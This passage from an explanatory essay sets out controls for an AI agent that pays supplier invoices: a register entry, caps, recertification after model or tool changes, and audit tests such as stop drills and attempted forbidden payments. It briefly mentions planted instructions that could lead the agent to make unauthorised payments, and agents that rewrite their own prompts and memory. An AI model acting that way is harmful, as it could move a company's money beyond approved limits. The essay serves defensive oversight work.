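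In figures published in 2026 by Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to infrastructure, 76% of organisations that gave AI systems too much access reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that applied least privilege. This is a correlation, although vendors and commentators may present it as the benefit of narrower permissions. Other factors could widen the gap. An organisation that has had an incident is more likely to conclude that its AI had too much access, and organisations that restrict permissions may also test more carefully or use AI for less dangerous work.

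The list of 300 invoices limits the possible loss whatever happens at other companies, so that comparison isn't needed to justify narrowing the payables agent's permissions.

### A register entry for the payables agent

COSO recommends an inventory of AI uses and gives a sample entry for a system that reads invoices. It lists the type, owner, objective, data sources, model, deployment and criticality. That is a good start for a system that only extracts information, but it has no place for the operator, the permissions or the caps. An entry for an agent that acts needs them:

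| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Pay the invoices due this week |
| Owner | Financial controller |
| Operator | The payables analyst, by name |
| Others who can affect it | Finance systems specialist, who writes its settings |
| Agent identity | Its own account, with a delegated token that identifies the analyst |
| Model, tools and data | Supplier and version; invoice search and payment tools; approved invoices and supplier terms |
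| Permissions | Read the 300 listed invoices and the 220 suppliers' names and terms; release one payment per listed invoice to the account on file |
| Caps across all the analyst's agents | $10,000 a payment; a pause after $144,000 to known accounts or $24,000 to new ones; 250 different supplier records |
| Actions needing approval | First payment to a new or changed account; payments that together exceed the account's limit; any change to settings or caps |
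| Approver | Supervisor for payments, controller for settings |
| Who can stop it | The analyst, supervisor or controller alone; two of them must agree to restart it |
| Time to stop | 6 minutes 15 seconds in the last drill |
| Events that trigger review | A new model, tool, data source, operator or set of instructions; a failed test; a change in how much money the bank can recover |
| Next review by date | Within six months |

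The agent's owner should have the authority to change it as well as be accountable for it, because an owner without that authority can only report problems. COSO makes the same point.

Much of the entry should come directly from the systems concerned, because permissions typed into a spreadsheet will soon differ from those the finance system enforces. The program that keeps the register can read the live permissions each night and report any difference from the approved entry. People still have to name the owner, explain the caps and decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

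The register also improves the ordinary access review. The analyst's manager would see the analyst's roles alongside every agent the analyst can direct, with each agent's permissions and caps. The manager could then see conflicts like the one the bank-details agent created.

### Recertifying after a change

An agent can change many times between two access reviews while its name and permissions stay the same. COSO wants significant changes to a model, prompt, data connection or safety filter, including changes a supplier makes, to trigger a new risk assessment before they affect operations.

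Shajari offers a way to decide what each change should affect. An agent's authority at any moment should depend on evidence that it can use that authority safely, and a piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence is valid if it is still sound in itself. It is applicable if it describes the present situation.

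Suppose the company has checked 2,000 of the agent's payments and found very few errors. On that basis, it lets routine payments go out without an individual review. The supplier then replaces the model. The 2,000 results are still genuine, but they describe a different model and no longer apply. A change can therefore work its way through several steps:

change in the agent or its surroundings → change in the evidence that applies → change in what the evidence supports → change in authority

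The process may stop at any step. If the supplier only moves the same model to another data centre, the evidence probably still applies and nothing else needs to change. If the evidence no longer applies, the agent's authority shrinks until new tests support restoring it. Good results can expand it again, but never beyond the permissions and caps that the accountable person has set in the register.

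An agent's authority may also have to change even if the agent has not changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its owner tested in calm markets. If the market becomes severely disrupted, the owner might lower the agent's limits, require approval for each trade, or restrict it to making recommendations.

The payables equivalent might be a bank that becomes worse at recovering mistaken payments. The $144,000 cap for known accounts was based on the company recovering three-quarters of the money. If it expected to recover nothing, it would have to lower that cap to $36,000 to keep the largest possible loss at $60,000.

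| Event | Evidence that may no longer apply | What to do until someone has retested |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | Error samples and stop drills | Pause for a check after every $60,000 |
| New tool | Tests of forbidden actions and of dangerous combinations | Keep the tool switched off |
| New data source | Tests with planted instructions | Let the agent read it only when it has no payment token |
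| New instructions or thresholds | Error samples | Try them on last month's invoices in a copy of the system |
| New operator, or a change of post | The check for conflicting duties | End the former operator's authority immediately |

The framework also needs to cover actions that have been authorised but not yet carried out. In Shajari's design, each change in authority increases a version number. An agent might get authorisation for a trade under version 41. If new evidence lowers the agent's limit while the trade is queued, the version becomes 42, and the system at the point of execution rejects the trade because its authorisation is out of date. A system that watched only for policy changes could have let the trade through, because nobody had edited a policy. The finance system could use the same method for payments that wait until 4 p.m.

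Shajari tested this in a simulated trading setting, where no order reached a real broker, so the results don't show how well it would work in a finance department. The method also works only if someone has recorded which conditions each piece of evidence depends on. If nobody recorded that the error sample applied to one model version, a new version would trigger nothing.

Agents that learn during use are harder to control. Shajari notes that some can revise their own prompts, skills and memory while keeping the same identity and credentials. The payables company could clear the agent's memory after each run, or treat lasting changes to memory as new instructions that need approval.

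Too many triggers would bring back the problem of managers confirming long lists without reading them. The company could run automated tests after every change and involve the owner only if a result changes or the agent gains something new, such as a tool. It should keep scheduled reviews as well, because some changes happen too gradually to trigger anything.

### Five tests for an auditor

Five tests would give an auditor better evidence of whether the controls work than checking that every field in the register has an entry. Whoever runs the tests should not direct, configure or own the agent.

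| Test | What the auditor does | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trace an action | Picks a payment from the bank statement and works back to the person who asked for it | The log is incomplete, or the agent acts under an identity that hides the operator |
| Attempt a forbidden action | Requests payment of an unlisted invoice with the agent's credentials | The limit exists in a policy or prompt, but the finance system does not enforce it |
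| Breach a cap | Requests more than the remaining amount, from one agent and then from ten at once | The cap does not block payments, or it counts each agent separately |
| Run a stop drill | Measures the time from the first wrong payment until no more can leave | The company could lose more than it thinks |
| Plant a bad request | Puts a false payment among the supervisor's real requests | A signed approval is weak evidence that anyone detected a problem |

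The auditor should start the trace from the bank statement, because choosing a payment from the log would miss any that were never logged. The auditor should also ask for the model version and instructions in force at the time. If the company can identify the analyst who started the run but not the instructions, it may not be able to tell whether the analyst or the person who configured the agent caused the error.

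The auditor should send a forbidden request, such as payment of an unlisted invoice, directly to the finance system using the agent's credentials, and check that the system rejects it and records the attempt. Asking the agent to make the payment is not enough, because a refusal shows only that the model declined on that occasion. A planted instruction might cause it to comply another time.

How the cap fails helps to locate the fault. If one agent can exceed it alone, the cap may not be connected to the payments it is meant to control, just as Knight Capital's $2 million limit was not connected to the firm's orders. If only simultaneous requests exceed the cap, the finance system is probably reading the balance before it has subtracted the other payments. A third attempt, in a new session, shows whether the count restarts.

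The auditor should run both tests in a copy of the payment system that moves no money. The results apply to the live system only if its settings match the copy's, so the auditor should compare the settings on the same day.

The result of a stop drill feeds directly into the limits. Suppose the company has set its payment rate on the assumption of a drill time of 6.25 minutes, allowing $60,000 at once and $22,400 a minute after that. If the next drill takes 20 minutes, the possible loss without any scheduled pause is

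$60,000 + 20 × $22,400 = $508,000

rather than $200,000. To return to $200,000, the company would have to lower the rate to $7,000 a minute or find out how to stop the agent faster. The cumulative caps would still pause the agent earlier if they worked, which is a good reason to test them too.

Planted requests need more repetition than the other tests, because people are less consistent than code. A supervisor who catches half of all bad payments has a one-in-eight chance of catching three planted ones in a row. Even if a supervisor catches all 20 of 20 planted payments, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The auditor should spread the planted requests over several months, make them resemble different kinds of fraud and error, and have the finance system block any that the supervisor approves.

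A supervisor who scores poorly is more likely to have too many requests, or too little information about each, than to be careless. Reprimanding them would probably make them refuse more legitimate payments for a few weeks. A better first response is to reduce the number of requests and show the unusual details more clearly. The auditor can then repeat the test.

COSO expects managers to work out the severity, cause and extent of each failure, assign someone to correct it, and record the result of a retest. It also suggests that, because generative AI is unpredictable, organisations may come to judge it by acceptable ranges of error instead of pass or fail. Such ranges make sense for measuring how accurately the agent matches invoices or how many planted requests a supervisor catches. Tests of a cap should still be pass or fail, since ordinary code enforces it.

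The company should also reduce the agent's authority as soon as a test fails, without waiting to find the cause. After a 20-minute drill, the lower payment rate should take effect the same day.
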